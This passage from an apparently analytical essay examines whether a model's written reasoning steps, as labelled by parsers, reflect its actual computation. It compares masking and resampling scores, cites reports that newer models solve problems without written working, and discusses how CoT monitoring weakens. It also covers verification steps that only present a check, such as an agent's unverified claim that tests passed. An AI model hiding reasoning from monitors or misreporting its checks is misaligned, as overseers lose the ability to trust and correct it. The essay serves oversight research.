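If the text shows how the model reasons, pairs of steps with high scores should tend to be the ones that the parser linked. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but chance is easy to beat because, at 1.3 to 2 links per step, fewer than one pair in a hundred is linked in traces of this length. The scores did not predict the links significantly better than a rule that ignores the model and links each step to the ones just before it.

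Linking each sentence to its immediate predecessor is a hard rule to beat. In the 18 × 25 example, it gives nine links, of which seven are right. But it misses the structure a reader would most want to recover, such as sentence 7 going back to the original problem after the failed attempt. Lee and colleagues conclude that the causal dependencies don't reflect the structure of the text, and that the distance between sentences explains most of the agreement between the two.

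### How far noise explains the mismatch

The masking scores are noisy, which weakens them considerably as evidence against the text. Bogdan and colleagues point out that blocking attention to a whole sentence puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The score also reflects changes in wording as well as in content. It can miss a real dependence too, because a model that has restated a result can read it from the restatement when the original is masked.

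*Thought Anchors* gives some idea of the noise by comparing masking with a version of resampling that measures how much one sentence raises the chance of another appearing later. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. If both measured the same true dependence equally well, with independent errors, each would correlate with it at only about 0.45, the square root of 0.20. But resampling includes indirect effects and masking tries to exclude them, so noise doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

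Parsers also identify links much less reliably than types, and a parser that misses distant links would make the nearest-step rule look better than it is. A fairer test would check whether the masking score identifies the linked step among candidates at the same distance, preferably using links labeled by people.

I would not, then, read the mismatch as proof that traces misrepresent the computation.

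The result means that masking scores cannot confirm that a parser's links are causal. It does not affect the resampling results for types, because those come from a different method and are averaged over many sentences.

Other findings from *ReasoningFlow* suggest that what the text says is related to how good the reasoning is. Explicit corrections were right more often than the steps they replaced, and a model's comments on its own steps correlated with whether those steps were correct. But these findings don't show that the model used the sentences in the way a reader would assume.

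### Reasoning that isn't written down

All of this evidence concerns sentences the model wrote. A parser can't label reasoning that a model does without writing it down, and recent models can do much more of this than earlier ones. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening.

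One of the institute's tests gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a broader set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks.

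The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model predicts text better, which is what developers aim for when they scale up. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for how well the chain of thought can be monitored, but expects monitoring to become harder.

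This undermines comparisons of step-type counts between generations of models. Suppose an older model writes out a check of every result and a newer one does the same checks without writing them out. The parser reports plenty of verification for the first and none for the second. Its labels are right in both cases, so a larger reference sample or a better correction for labelling errors wouldn't help.

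A model may rely on its written steps even for problems it could solve without them, and it still needs a trace for the problems it couldn't. A researcher can estimate how much the model needs the trace by running the same problems with written reasoning switched off. If the model solves 30% of them that way and 80% with a trace, it needs the written steps for many of the problems. If the figures are 78% and 80%, the labels mostly describe text that the model could have done without.

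Step types can still help with oversight, mainly by showing a reader where to look. If a model plans something it shouldn't do in one of its steps, that step is worth investigating regardless of the computation that produced it. The absence of such a step is much weaker evidence that the model had no such plan. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. For agents, that evidence can show whether the model did what a step's label suggests. If a coding agent writes "I reran the tests and they pass", the parser labels the step verification, and a reader can check the command log to see whether the tests ran.

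### What a verification label shows

Most checks in a mathematics trace leave no such log. One trace in *Thought Anchors* shows that a check can look right and influence the text but still miss the error. The problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of the correct 90.

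It then wrote that the difference seemed large, which made a later sentence about going through each step again 32 percentage points more likely. Near the end it wrote "let me check the hundreds place for 4's again". That sentence made the confirmation after it 43 points more likely and the trace's final answer statement 41 points more likely. But the hundreds count was already right, and the trace ended with a wrong answer. A parser that labelled these sentences as checking would be correct, and a causal analysis would show that they affected later sentences.

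Testing whether a model's checks work requires an error for the model to find. In the 18 × 25 example, a researcher could change the model's result from 450 to 430, keep the words "Let me check by dividing by 25", and have the model continue from there many times. If the check works, the model would usually get 17.2 and reject the result. If it writes "430 ÷ 25 = 18, so that's right", it has written a verification step without checking the result. Repeating the experiment with the correct 450 would show how often the model rejects correct results. Without such a test or an outside record, a "verification" label shows only that the text presents a check.
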